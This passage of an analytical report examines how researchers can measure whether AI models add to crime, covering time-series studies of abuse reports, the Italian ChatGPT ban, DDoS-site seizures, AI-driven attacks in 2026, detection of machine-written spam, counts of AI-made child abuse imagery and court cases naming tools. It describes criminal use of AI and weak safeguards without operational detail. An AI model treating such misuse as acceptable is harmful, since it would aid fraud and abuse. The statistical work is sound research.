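If ChatGPT had caused the increase, reports would probably have climbed over several months rather than jumped immediately, because offenders had to hear about it, learn what it could do and change how they worked. The size of the jump is also surprising. If unskilled offenders still gained little from AI coding tools in 2025, as *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* found, it is hard to see how a much weaker model could have increased the world's reported malicious addresses by a quarter almost at once.

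However, β2 doesn't show that the jump came in the week of the release. The equation allows for only one break, on a date the researcher chooses, and a sharp rise a month earlier or later would also make β2 large. A simple check is to run the same regression with false dates, such as 30 August 2022. If many of them also produce significant jumps, the jump at ChatGPT's release is weak evidence that the release had an effect. Luu and Samuel do not report this check.

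Reports could also rise because more people are reporting. When a firm connects its security systems to AbuseIPDB, it can begin reporting addresses that were already attacking it. Chainabuse receives more reports as more victims learn about it. Counting only the reports from members who were active throughout the period would largely remove this problem.

Some of the reported addresses may have nothing to do with crime. Luu and Samuel note that the activity they measure ranges from harmless web scraping (the automated copying of web pages) to ransomware. AI companies scrape the web for training data, so ChatGPT's success could have encouraged competitors to collect more text, which would have caused some of the jump in reported addresses without adding any crime.

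For cryptocurrency scams, an obvious rival explanation is the collapse of the exchange FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT appeared. Many customers lost access to their money, which made them targets for fraudsters offering to recover it, and the news made other investors examine their own losses more closely. Weekly data provide fewer than three observations between the two events, so the equation cannot separate their effects.

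The equation also has no term for the time of year, and the AbuseIPDB series contains only one December, which begins the day after ChatGPT's release. If malicious traffic always rises at Christmas, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would include some of that rise.

Busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks, but an ordinary regression treats each week as independent, which makes the standard errors too small. Luu and Samuel therefore refitted both series with a model that allows for correlation between weeks. The jump in malicious addresses stayed at 1.12 million and remained highly significant, although its standard error grew to 307,000. For the scam reports, they also controlled for the price of Bitcoin, in case rising prices attracted more criminals. The jump fell only slightly, to 700 a week, but its standard error more than doubled, to 328, and the confidence interval widened to 58–1,342.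 The continuing rise in scam reports after the release was no longer significant (p = 0.263).

The jumps therefore remain, and price changes alone don't explain the one in scam reports. But controlling for the price of Bitcoin does not control for FTX, which could have increased scam reports in ways largely unrelated to the price. The scam data also has an unexplained gap. The coefficients imply about 163,000 reports over the period, but Luu and Samuel say the dataset has 281,115. A regression of this kind should reproduce the total, so some reports seem to be missing from the regression.

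Luu and Samuel advise caution in inferring causation, because observational data often leave out other influences. They say adding a control series, one that the event did not affect, would strengthen the method, but they did not use one. Their study is good evidence that both kinds of report rose around the end of 2022, but weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the increase.

### Adding an unaffected comparison

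Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period:

effect = (after − before, affected group) − (after − before, unaffected group)

Suppose a model becomes available in one country in January and in its neighbour a year later. During that year, monthly fraud reports rise from 1,000 to 1,300 in the first country and from 1,000 to 1,200 in the neighbour. A before-and-after comparison in the first country would attribute all 300 extra monthly reports to the model. If reports there would also have risen by 200 without the model, as they did in the neighbour, the estimate falls to 100.

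The method assumes that without the model, reports in both countries would have changed by the same amount. Researchers usually check whether the two moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more credible, but this cannot prove it, because a large data breach in only one country could still make them diverge later.

A worldwide release leaves no country without the model to serve as a comparison, but a ban in one country can create one. On 31 March 2023 the Italian authorities banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the ban to study software development. It compared the weekly activity of Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with that of users in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. The same design could be used to study crime.

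Many Italians got around the block, however. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizable but short-lived fall in output after the ban, and attributes the recovery to users who regained access. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) looked for signs of this in Google searches, using a synthetic control, which combines data from other countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. Over the first working week, the share of searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, was 20.6 percentage points higher than this estimate. The increase was largest on the first working day and faded over the next three, as one would expect if people stopped searching once they found a way in.

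This leakage makes an effect look smaller than it is, and offenders had at least as much reason as programmers to look for a way around the ban. If ChatGPT had been adding 10% to some crime and 60% of the offenders who used it got around the ban, that crime would have fallen by only about 4%.

The ban also applied to people using ChatGPT in Italy, and victims' reports reveal little about where an offender was. A fraudster in another country could still use ChatGPT to write to Italians in fluent Italian. A study of the ban would need data on crimes committed from Italy, such as attacks from Italian internet addresses, which AbuseIPDB records. This measure is imperfect because attackers often work through other people's hijacked computers. With only four weeks of data, the study could detect only a large effect.

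A launch staggered by language would give researchers a longer period to study. If a voice-cloning service added Czech in March and Slovak in September, they could compare scam calls in the two languages during the six months between. This works better for hosted services than for open-weight models, which people everywhere can download on the same day. For an open-weight release, researchers have to use languages that the model handles badly or crimes that it cannot help with as the comparison.

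Comparing different crimes brings back the problem of displacement. Suppose a new model leads 100 burglars to switch to online fraud, each still committing one crime a month. Monthly fraud rises by 100 and burglary falls by 100. A difference-in-differences estimate that treats burglary as unaffected would be 100 − (−100) = 200 extra crimes a month, although the total has not changed. A suitable comparison is a crime that AI can't help with and that offenders are unlikely to give up for the crime being studied.

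### Tools switched on and off

When a company adds a capability and later withdraws it, researchers can check whether related crime rose and then fell. In early 2026, people used the image-editing feature of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to make sexual images from photographs of real people, and xAI then restricted the feature. If the feature increased the number of such images, that number should have risen when the feature became available and fallen after the restriction. A general increase in online abuse could explain a rise, but it would not explain a fall after the restriction.

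However, a fall in the number of images after a restriction would not prove that the restriction caused the fall. Companies tend to restrict a feature when misuse is at its worst, and the number might have dropped anyway as the fashion passed or bad publicity put people off. Some users may also have switched to another tool, so researchers would have to count images across many sites or use reports from victims. A staged restriction would help because, if a company restricted free accounts a week before paying ones, for example, researchers could compare the two groups during that week.

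Several studies of this kind have already examined police action against older criminal tools. Attack-for-hire sites let customers flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic for as little as a few dollars a month. Like AI models, they let people with little technical skill commit crimes that once required expertise. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized the domains of 48 of these sites, about half of those then operating. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tested for an abrupt change in the number of attacks, using four independent sources: two networks of decoy servers (Hopscotch and AmpPot), alerts from the security company NETSCOUT, and the totals that the sites themselves advertise.

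Their model included terms for the long-term trend and the time of year. It also included a term for Christmas 2021, when the police seized nothing. The modelled changes below convert their coefficients into percentages:

| Source of attack counts | Weekly attacks before and after the seizures | Modelled change, December 2022 | Modelled change, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 → 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
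| AmpPot | 80,000 → 40,000 | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | 100,000 → 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks | 300,000 → 240,000 | −1% (not significant) | −20% |
| Sites' own totals | 55 million → 45 million | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

UDP and TCP are two methods of sending internet traffic. Attack-for-hire sites rely heavily on UDP, so TCP attacks serve as a rough comparison group. The number of TCP attacks also fell by a fifth, but in the model, the season and the trend account for almost all of that drop. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made it look like the result of police action.

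A seasonal dip can easily be mistaken for an effect of the seizures. As the last column shows, UDP attacks in two of the series fell about as much at Christmas 2021 as they did after the seizures a year later. Vu and colleagues still think the seizures had an effect, because all four sources show a significant fall in December 2022 and only some do in 2021. They put the overall fall at 20–40%, but treat this as an upper limit on the effect, since part of the fall may be the usual Christmas dip. The fall lasted six weeks at most. When the FBI seized another 13 domains in May 2023, the number of attacks did not change significantly.

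In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) used data from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found a similarly temporary fall after the FBI took down 15 such sites in December 2018. One of the sites was soon running again under a new domain.

More than half of the sites seized in December 2022 came back, typically within a day, but they attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than before. The number of attacks still recovered, perhaps because customers moved to new sites. Many attacks therefore depended on a particular site for only a few weeks. If offenders who lost access to an AI model could replace it as easily, most of the crime that depended on it would return within weeks. The comparison is imperfect because the police also made arrests and set up fake attack sites to frighten customers. Those measures may have prevented attacks that losing a website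 alone would not have.

Vu and colleagues also describe an earlier campaign that combined an on-off design with a comparison group. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency ran Google adverts, only in the UK, warning people who searched for attack services that using them was illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The difference disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. Any other cause would have to have affected only Britain and ended at about the same time as the adverts, so the study is much stronger evidence than a single break in a worldwide series.

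### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks in which AI agents carry out much of the work. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Yet on 3 November, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), officials were still saying that experts had not seen the exploitation of software flaws rise to match the surge in flaws discovered. The two statements may be compatible, since investigations take time and a rise can become clear only weeks later. But the date the rise began is uncertain, and a test for a break in the trend needs both a date and weekly counts.

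Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June 2026, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. Reports therefore rose from about 10 a day in September to 52 a day in early October, compared with an average of between three and four a day in the previous financial year.

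Ordinary variation is unlikely to produce an increase of that size, but the reports are not independent. When hackers break into a company that stores data for others, each of its customers may have to file a report. On 13 November an attack on a single Japanese service, KARTE, affected about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). One incident like this could generate more reports than the commission had received in the previous six months. A few attacks on service providers could therefore account for much of the October surge, and a statistical test that treated the 830 reports as separate attacks would make the result look much more certain than it is. Researchers should count attacks, or at least group the reports by the provider that the hackers broke into.

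Monthly reports had already passed 200 in July and kept rising through September, so an analyst who compared October with the spring would attribute that earlier growth to whatever happened in October. Publicity could also have added reports, if companies that read about the attacks searched their own systems and found older breaches.

Researchers can test for changes in reporting by looking at accidental data leaks, such as lost laptops or files emailed to the wrong person, which AI attack tools cannot cause. If reports of these accidents also multiplied in October, companies were probably reporting more readily. If accident reports stayed level while reports of hacking rose fivefold, the increase in hacking was probably real.

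Even a real increase would be hard to attribute to one release. Much of the concern is about Artex, a free program that directs a language model through the stages of a cyberattack. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) dates its release to August, but *FBI* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) dates it to July, a difference that matters to an analyst looking for a break in monthly data. Artex can use almost any model, including Claude and GPT, although the FBI found that attackers mostly used cheap Chinese ones, above all DeepSeek's Flash models. The NCSC named five similar programs and attributed the low cost of attacks to combining them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

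If an attack requires both a program like Artex and a cheap, capable model, then removing either would prevent it. The attack therefore counts towards the uplift of both, and adding the two uplifts would count it twice. The uplift from DeepSeek's models also depends on how easily attackers could have switched to another company's models, which the Japanese series cannot show.

The number of detected attacks may also have grown faster than the harm. The NCSC says these programs are noisy and easy to detect, and the FBI describes them as making large numbers of attempts. An automated intruder that tries 3,000 weaknesses sets off alarms even when it fails, while a human who quietly tries three may leave few traces. This affects the Japanese figures less, since they count leaks of personal data.

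Artex's author withdrew it from GitHub on 8 October, but copies had already spread, so the withdrawal can't serve as the second half of an on-off test. Cox (2026), in *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'*, spoke to several people who were distributing the tool. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of them belong to security researchers, but the tool clearly did not disappear. An analyst who treated 8 October as the date when offenders lost access would wrongly conclude that they had never needed it. Withdrawing an open-weight model would create the same problem.

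The combined evidence makes a real rise in AI-assisted attacks likely. Agencies in several countries describe the same tools, and the FBI has examined copies of Artex that attackers controlled. No one yet knows how much of the rise would have happened without AI, and the share that any one model added is even less certain.

### How small an effect the tests can detect

The October surge in Japan was visible without statistical analysis, but most releases probably add far less crime. Detecting these smaller effects depends on statistical power, the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. This requires a true effect of about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for the 5% risk plus 0.84 for the 80% power).

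Suppose the yearly total of some crime varies by 10% around its trend by chance, and many earlier years have established that trend precisely. The standard error for the first year after a release is then 10%, and the smallest effect the test can reliably detect is 2.8 × 10%, or 28%. With only one earlier year for comparison, the standard error rises to about 14% and the smallest detectable effect to about 40%.

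Individuals in England and Wales experience about 4.5 million frauds a year, according to the victimisation survey, so 28% is roughly 1.3 million frauds. If a release added 10%, or 450,000 frauds, a study with a standard error of 10% would find a significant effect only about 17% of the time. Only estimates of about 20% or more would count as significant, so any study that detected the effect would overstate it by at least a factor of two. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published estimates of small effects will be too high.

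Weekly data help, but less than the number of weeks suggests. Suppose weekly counts vary by 20% and each week is independent of the last. Comparing the year before a release with the year after could detect an effect as small as about 11%. In Luu and Samuel's data, however, the correlation between one week's deviation from the trend and the next week's was about 0.6. This correlation doubles the standard error, which raises the smallest detectable effect to about 22%.

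An unaffected comparison group can help more if it moves closely with the affected one. In the yearly example, the standard error was 10%. If a second group's total varies by the same amount, and the chance variations in the two groups have a correlation of 0.9, most of the noise cancels out and the smallest detectable effect falls from 28% to about 12.5%. At a correlation of 0.5, the comparison does not improve precision, and below that it makes the estimate less precise. Even then, it may still be worth having because it removes the influence of events that hit both groups, such as the collapse of an exchange.

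Waiting for more data can also dilute the effect being measured. Four independent years after a release would halve the standard error and lower the smallest detectable effect from 28% to 14%. But if an equally capable model would have appeared within six months, the crime that the release added is concentrated in those six months. A 28% increase over half a year averages out to only 3.5% over four years, far below the 14% that the test could detect.

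A study can therefore find "no significant change" even if a released model has added a lot of crime. If the estimate is zero and the standard error is 10%, the 95% confidence interval includes a rise of almost 20%, which would be nearly 900,000 more frauds a year in England and Wales.

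## Counting machine-made material in spam and abuse imagery

Because tests on crime totals miss small effects, some researchers examine the criminal material itself. They take a collection of it, such as the emails that a security company blocks, and estimate what share a generative model produced. This share doesn't depend on victims noticing AI, and it can reveal a change long before crime totals do. But it measures how often criminals use AI, and they might have committed many of the same crimes without it. This is a serious limitation for email but less so for sexual abuse imagery, where making the material is itself the crime.

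### The Columbia and Barracuda email study

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-security company Barracuda carried out the first large study of this kind. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious and unwanted emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. It estimated that by the end of this period language models were producing at least 51% of spam (unwanted bulk email) and 14% of business email compromise messages.

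Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a model wrote a given email from 2025, but people wrote almost all emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If a detector flags 5 in every 1,000 of those older emails, its false alarm rate is about 0.5%. Detectors also miss some machine-written text. To check for this, Hao and colleagues ran the detectors on a varied set of emails they had generated with language models.

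They used three detection methods, and all three showed that language model use had risen steadily since ChatGPT's release. The 51% and 14% come from the most precise method, the one whose flags are most often correct. A method this precise tends to miss more machine-written emails, so it makes sense to treat the two shares as minimums.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the machine-written emails were more formal than the others, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language. They were no more urgent, although urgency is a main way fraudsters pressure victims. Some of the spam was a single message reworded several ways, and attackers seemed to be testing which wording got past filters and attracted clicks. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, Hao told Wang (2025) that attackers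 were mainly using AI to improve their emails and had not changed their strategies. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so fraudsters who write poor English had an obvious use for AI.

The sample contains only emails that Barracuda detected. If machine-written emails are better at evading filters, they make up a larger share of what reaches inboxes than of the sample. This is plausible, since in laboratory tests SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, accepted up to 74% of spam as legitimate after a language model had rewritten it. The sample also comes from one company's customers, who may not receive the same mix of spam as everyone else.

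The researchers could see only the finished email, not how the sender produced it, as the news site CybersecAsia notes. A detector may flag an email that a model composed from a one-line request or one that a fraudster wrote and then asked a model to correct. The difference matters for uplift because a fraudster who only wants corrections could have used an ordinary grammar checker.

### Correcting for detector error

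The share of emails that a detector flags is not the share that models wrote. The flagged emails include the machine-written ones that the detector catches and the human-written ones that it flags by mistake:

observed share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

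Suppose a detector flags 10% of emails, catches 80% of machine-written ones and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. The true share of machine-written emails is (10% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or about 6.7%. In a batch of 1,000 emails, models wrote about 67, and the detector catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 that people wrote, so nearly half of the 100 flagged emails are human-written. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

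The estimate is only as good as the two error rates. The table applies several invented rates to a detector that flags 10% of emails and to one that flags 51%:

| Observed share | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 80% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 8% | 80% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 5% | 60% | 9.1% |
| 51% | 5% | 80% | 61% |
| 51% | 8% | 80% | 60% |
| 51% | 5% | 60% | 84% |

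A slightly higher false alarm rate can account for most of the observed share of machine-written text when that share is small. False alarms hardly matter when the share is large, but a low detection rate can still leave a great deal of machine-written text uncounted.

A detector's false positive rate and detection rate can both change over time. Researchers can use emails from before ChatGPT to measure how often a detector wrongly flagged human writing in 2022, but they must assume the rate was the same in 2025. It could have risen if more people used grammar checkers or picked up phrases from model-written text. Nobody can measure the 2025 rate in the same way, because no large collection of emails from that year is certain to be human-written. The detection rate can fall when criminals switch to newer models or give them instructions that the researchers did not think of.

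These problems make the 14% figure for business email compromise less certain than the 51% figure for spam. If no spam were machine-written, the false alarm rate would have to have risen to 51%, which is not credible. Language models were clearly writing a large part of spam by 2025, though the exact share is uncertain.

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on phishing written by language models, cites a more recent industry report in which 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. The difference from Barracuda's 51% doesn't establish a rise, because the two figures cover different kinds of email and "signs of AI use" may be a looser test. Without that test's error rates, nobody can correct the 82.6% for misclassified emails either.

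Machine-written text is even harder to detect in scams sent by text message because the messages are short. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of messaging scams that people had shared on Reddit, could not separate human from machine-written messages or estimate how much language models had influenced them. It also notes that phishing kits, cheap packages for setting up fake messages and websites, became more widely available during the study period. These kits help unskilled offenders start small campaigns, so a rise in such campaigns would not necessarily be due to AI.

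### From a share to an amount of crime

Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the machine-written share doesn't show how much uplift a model provides. Suppose spammers send a million emails a month and defraud 100 people. If they start using a model to write half of those emails and still defraud 100 people, the machine-written share is 50% and the uplift is zero. If they instead keep writing a million emails themselves and use the model to write a million more that are just as successful, the share is again 50%, but the number of victims doubles to 200. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how many emails the spammers sent and how many people they defrauded, both before and after they adopted the model.

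For ordinary spam, the first case is probably more accurate. Spammers can send one text to millions of people, so writing it already took little effort per recipient, and the volume depends more on how many messages they can get delivered. Much spam is also just unwanted advertising. Business email compromise takes more work per victim, because the fraudster has to write to a particular person about a plausible payment and answer any questions. A model that saves an hour on each attempt could allow many more attempts. The 14% share of business email compromise could therefore represent more added crime than the 51% share of spam.

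Better writing might also raise the success rate, but there is little evidence for this. Chen and colleagues found that most studies test whether machine-written phishing looks plausible, and few measure whether people click, give away information or pay. They warn against treating fluent text as evidence of effective phishing. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that personalised emails had almost three times the click rate of generic ones, whether a person or a model had written the generic ones. This suggests that a spammer gains little from having a model write generic messages, and much more from having it tailor messages to each recipient.

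The Columbia researchers were not very worried about machine-written text. Asaf Cidon, one of them, said in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that cheap voice cloning worried him more because it could make impersonation much more effective. A count of machine-written emails would not capture that change, and could fall if fraudsters moved from email to the phone.

The share of material that is machine-written also doesn't identify which model the criminals used, which matters when estimating the effect of a single release. *Malla* (2024), a study of services that sell language models to criminals, tried to trace real attacks to particular services. The researchers had the services produce malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites, then looked for matches among real examples. They could not attribute any of the real emails or websites to the services. The closest email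 scored only 0.64 on a similarity measure where identical texts score 1.

For the code, the researchers searched VirusTotal, a malware-detection service, for files with the same hash, a digital fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and found none. This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services, because a model rarely gives the same answer twice and changing a single character gives a file a different hash.

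### Counts of AI-made abuse imagery

The best-known counts of AI-made images of child sexual abuse come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that assesses reports of abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. Its analysts recorded 449,298 criminal images in 2025 and judged 4,586 of them, about 1%, to be AI-made, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

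Videos changed far more. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives 13 AI-made videos for 2024 and 3,440 for 2025, which the IWF later revised to 3,443. Images and videos together came to 8,029, a rise of 14% on the previous year, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*. This implies a total of about 7,000 in 2024, almost all of them images:

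| IWF count | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made images | About 7,000 | 4,586 |
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| AI-made images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 |
| Confirmed reports of abuse imagery, with or without AI | 291,730 | 311,610 |

The 14% rise combines a fall of about a third in images with a very large rise in videos. Offenders may have moved from images to videos as the tools improved. But the IWF counts what its analysts find, which is not a random sample of what exists. Some creators make large sets of images of the same child, so finding or missing a few sets could change the yearly figure considerably. These sets also mean that the image count does not measure the number of victims.

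The analysts classify AI-made material by realism and severity. UK law treats an image that people cannot distinguish from a photograph as a photograph, and the count of 4,586 includes only these realistic images. Analysts put cartoons and other obviously artificial images on a separate list, and in 2025 they judged that 81 AI-made images belonged there. Better image models can therefore raise the main count even if offenders make no more images, because more of those images pass for photographs.

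The IWF sorts material into three legal categories, from A (the most severe) to C. AI-made images were more likely than other images to be in category A (23% compared with 15%) and in category C (64% compared with 50%). The difference in category A was larger for videos. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, reports that 65% of AI-made videos were in category A, compared with 43% of other videos. A combined count of images and videos hides these differences.

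Analysts can also be wrong about whether AI made an image. They used to look for an overly polished appearance, but the IWF says this no longer works because many AI-made images now look like ordinary, poorly lit photographs. Because the AI-made share is only 1%, small labelling errors can greatly distort the count. If analysts wrongly labelled just 0.5% of real photographs as AI-made, about half of the 4,586 would be mistakes. If they instead made no false alarms but missed half of the AI-made images, the true number would be about 9,200. The IWF could adapt the method Hao and colleagues used for email by mixing in images it had recorded before image generators became available and counting how many its analysts labelled as AI-made.

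The 1% also understates the AI-made share of recently made material, because photographs of abuse can circulate for decades, while all realistic AI-made images are recent. The IWF's *Annual Report 2025* counts 317,101 images and videos that were new to its list of known material that year. If all 8,029 AI-made items were among them, they made up about 2.5%. The share of recently made material may be higher still, since a photograph can already be years old when it is first listed.

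### Why the case is stronger for open-weight image models

Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from open models higher for sexual imagery than for hacking. One reason to take imagery more seriously is that an email is only a means to fraud, and the victim may lose the same amount of money whether a person or a model wrote it. But making an abuse image is itself a crime, and an image of a real child harms that child again. So each AI-made image counts towards the uplift unless the offender would have made a similar one by other means.

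Offenders also have reason to depend on open weights, because they can adapt a downloaded model to depict a particular person and its developer cannot stop them. The IWF has found subscription sites offering models of individual children, some clearly based on known victims. Offenders would struggle to build such a service on a hosted model whose owner enforced its rules, but not every owner does so effectively, as the sexual images people made with Grok showed. Hosted models are therefore a partial substitute, and open weights provide less uplift where hosted models have poor safeguards.

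Older tools were a weaker substitute for generative AI in making images than in writing text. A fraudster could already copy a phishing template in seconds, but making a convincing fake photograph in Photoshop takes skill and time. Face-swapping software is quicker, but it needs an existing picture to put the face into. These tools still produced a lot of material, so some AI-made still images replace ones offenders would have made with older software. Realistic video was much harder to fake by hand, so offenders would probably have made at most a small fraction of the 3,443 AI-made videos with older tools.

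It is harder to tell whether AI-made material replaces recordings of real abuse. If some offenders watched it instead of seeking out new recordings, it might reduce demand for them, which would count against the uplift. The IWF's totals cannot show whether this happens. Confirmed reports rose by 7% in 2025, but most of them have nothing to do with AI. Even if every AI-made image or video had replaced a real one, the number of real ones would have fallen by less than 2%, too little to distinguish from the usual yearly changes. The IWF believes that viewing AI-made material can instead make offenders more likely to abuse children in person. If so, the models add crimes that no count of images includes. Neither effect would undo the harm to the real children whose likenesses offenders use.

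All of this points to a substantial uplift from open-weight image models as a group, but the next release may add much less. Offenders keep the models they already downloaded, so a new one adds only what the old ones could not do, or could not do as well. A model that makes slightly sharper still images might add very little, while the first open model to make convincing video could add a lot. The IWF's yearly counts combine all AI tools, so they cannot show how much any one model contributed. Prosecutors can sometimes name the software an offender used, because police have searched the offender's computer.

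## Prosecutions and abuse reports that name the tool

A criminal case can link a particular crime to a particular model, which crime totals and text detectors cannot do. AI companies can also make this link when they find offenders among their own users. Both sources can be reliable about what an offender did with AI. But police and companies see only an unrepresentative sample of the crimes, and they have little reason to ask what the offender would have done without the model.

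### From the offence to the court record

A court record can name a model only if somebody notices the crime, police find a suspect, investigators identify the model from the suspect's devices or accounts, and prosecutors have a reason to mention it.

An American case got through all of these steps, according to the appeal court's opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The user had also told the minor that he made them by typing prompts into Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. Police linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer with a background in AI, and searched his home and laptop. They recovered his prompts from the devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing,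 and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*. These are still allegations, since the case had not gone to trial when the appeal court ruled in August 2026.

The possession charge against Anderegg requires a link to interstate or foreign commerce, so prosecutors planned to prove that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet and that his computer had travelled in interstate commerce. Without that requirement, they might not have needed to name the model.

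Even in this case the attribution is incomplete. Stable Diffusion is a family of models, and neither the court's opinion nor the Justice Department's announcement gives a version. Anderegg had also allegedly added components that let the program produce explicit images. An analyst estimating one release's contribution would have to separate it from the contributions of the other versions and the add-ons.

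Most crimes committed with a model never lead to a prosecution that names it. Suppose people commit 1,000 crimes with a certain model. Police learn of 200, find a suspect in 20, examine devices in 12 and identify the model in six, and prosecutors mention it in three. These numbers are invented, but a researcher who saw only the three cases would need to know the rate at every step to estimate the total. The rates also differ between crimes. Platforms in the United States must report child abuse imagery that they know about, whereas the victim of a well-written phishing email may never suspect that AI was involved.

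Japanese police figures give an idea of how many cases are lost at the step where police establish whether the offender used generative AI. In its yearly review of cyber threats, *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について*, Japan's National Police Agency (2026) counted 114 cases in 2025 in which someone used generative AI, editing apps or similar tools to turn pictures of real children into sexual images. Police established the use of generative AI in 24 of them (21%). The other 90 include cases where the offender used an ordinary editing app and may include some where police could not tell whether AI was used, so 21% is a minimum for AI's share.

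Reports can also omit the name of a model that investigators have identified. The same review lists six cases of unauthorised computer access in which the suspects used "generative AI", without naming a model in any of them. News reports citing the police had already named ChatGPT in at least two. Unauthorised access is the same offence whichever chatbot wrote the program, so the agency had no legal reason to keep the name.

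Five of the six entries concern teenagers. The list is only a selection, and Japanese police solved 15,108 cybercrime cases that year. Still, police plausibly catch young amateurs more easily than professional gangs abroad. One teenager in the phone-contract case described below said he wanted attention on social media, and seeking attention makes an offender easier to catch. If amateurs also gain more from a chatbot than professionals do, an analyst who applies amateurs' gains to all offenders will overestimate the uplift.

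### Chat logs and models run at home

When an offender uses a hosted model, the developer may have a record of the account, internet addresses, times, and every prompt and reply. Police can request these records even if the suspect has thrown away the phone. The company can search for similar prompts from other accounts, so one case can lead to several more. In Sydney in 2026, police alleged that ChatGPT had helped a man write code for a breach of court data and had given him "coaching", according to Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026). Police could hardly have made such a specific allegation without the conversation or a confession.

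Chat logs show what the offender asked and what the model replied, but not whether the offender used the answer or whether it worked. The company may have deleted old conversations, and the account may be in somebody else's name. If the offender bought resold access, as some of the attackers in autumn 2026 did, the log may identify only the reseller.

With a downloaded model, the only records are on the user's own devices, and no company has a copy. If police seize the devices intact, the evidence can be better than a chat log, because investigators may find the exact model file, the add-ons and the prompts next to the finished images. But Japan's National Police Agency says offenders often encrypt their data or destroy their devices.

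Court records tend to understate the use of open-weight models. Suppose offenders commit 500 frauds with a hosted model and 500 with a downloaded one. If investigators identify the tool in 4% of the first group and 1% of the second, the records contain 20 cases for the hosted model and 5 for the downloaded one. The hosted model then looks four times as harmful, although both were used in the same number of frauds.

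Sometimes investigators can tell from a criminal's software that it uses AI. In July 2025, somebody posing as a government employee abroad emailed malware to government agencies. Analysts at the National Police Agency found that the program contained no attack commands and used a generative AI service to write them after infecting a computer. The program could not work without AI, but the attack probably could have been carried out without it, since malware authors normally write the commands into the program beforehand.

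### What offenders could have done without AI

The table lists seven cases, including two recent American ones. For most of them, the public record shows how the offender used AI but not whether they needed it.

| Case | Tool | What the AI did | Other skills, tools or openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderegg, US (awaiting trial) | Stable Diffusion | Made abuse images | Background in AI; add-on components |
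| Koppenhaver, US (convicted June 2026) | An AI image website | Depicted celebrities as abused minors | Ordinary photo-editing software |
| Hayashi, Japan (convicted October 2024) | An "unofficial" ChatGPT | Wrote ransomware code | No IT background |
| Phone contracts, Japan (arrests early 2025) | ChatGPT | Helped write a program to order phone lines | Bought passwords; a weak identity check |
| Internet cafés, Japan (arrest December 2025) | ChatGPT | Helped write a program to extract members' data | An interest in finding flaws |
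| Streaming accounts, Japan (arrest July 2026) | ChatGPT | Helped write a program to cancel accounts | Years of programming; found the flaw himself |
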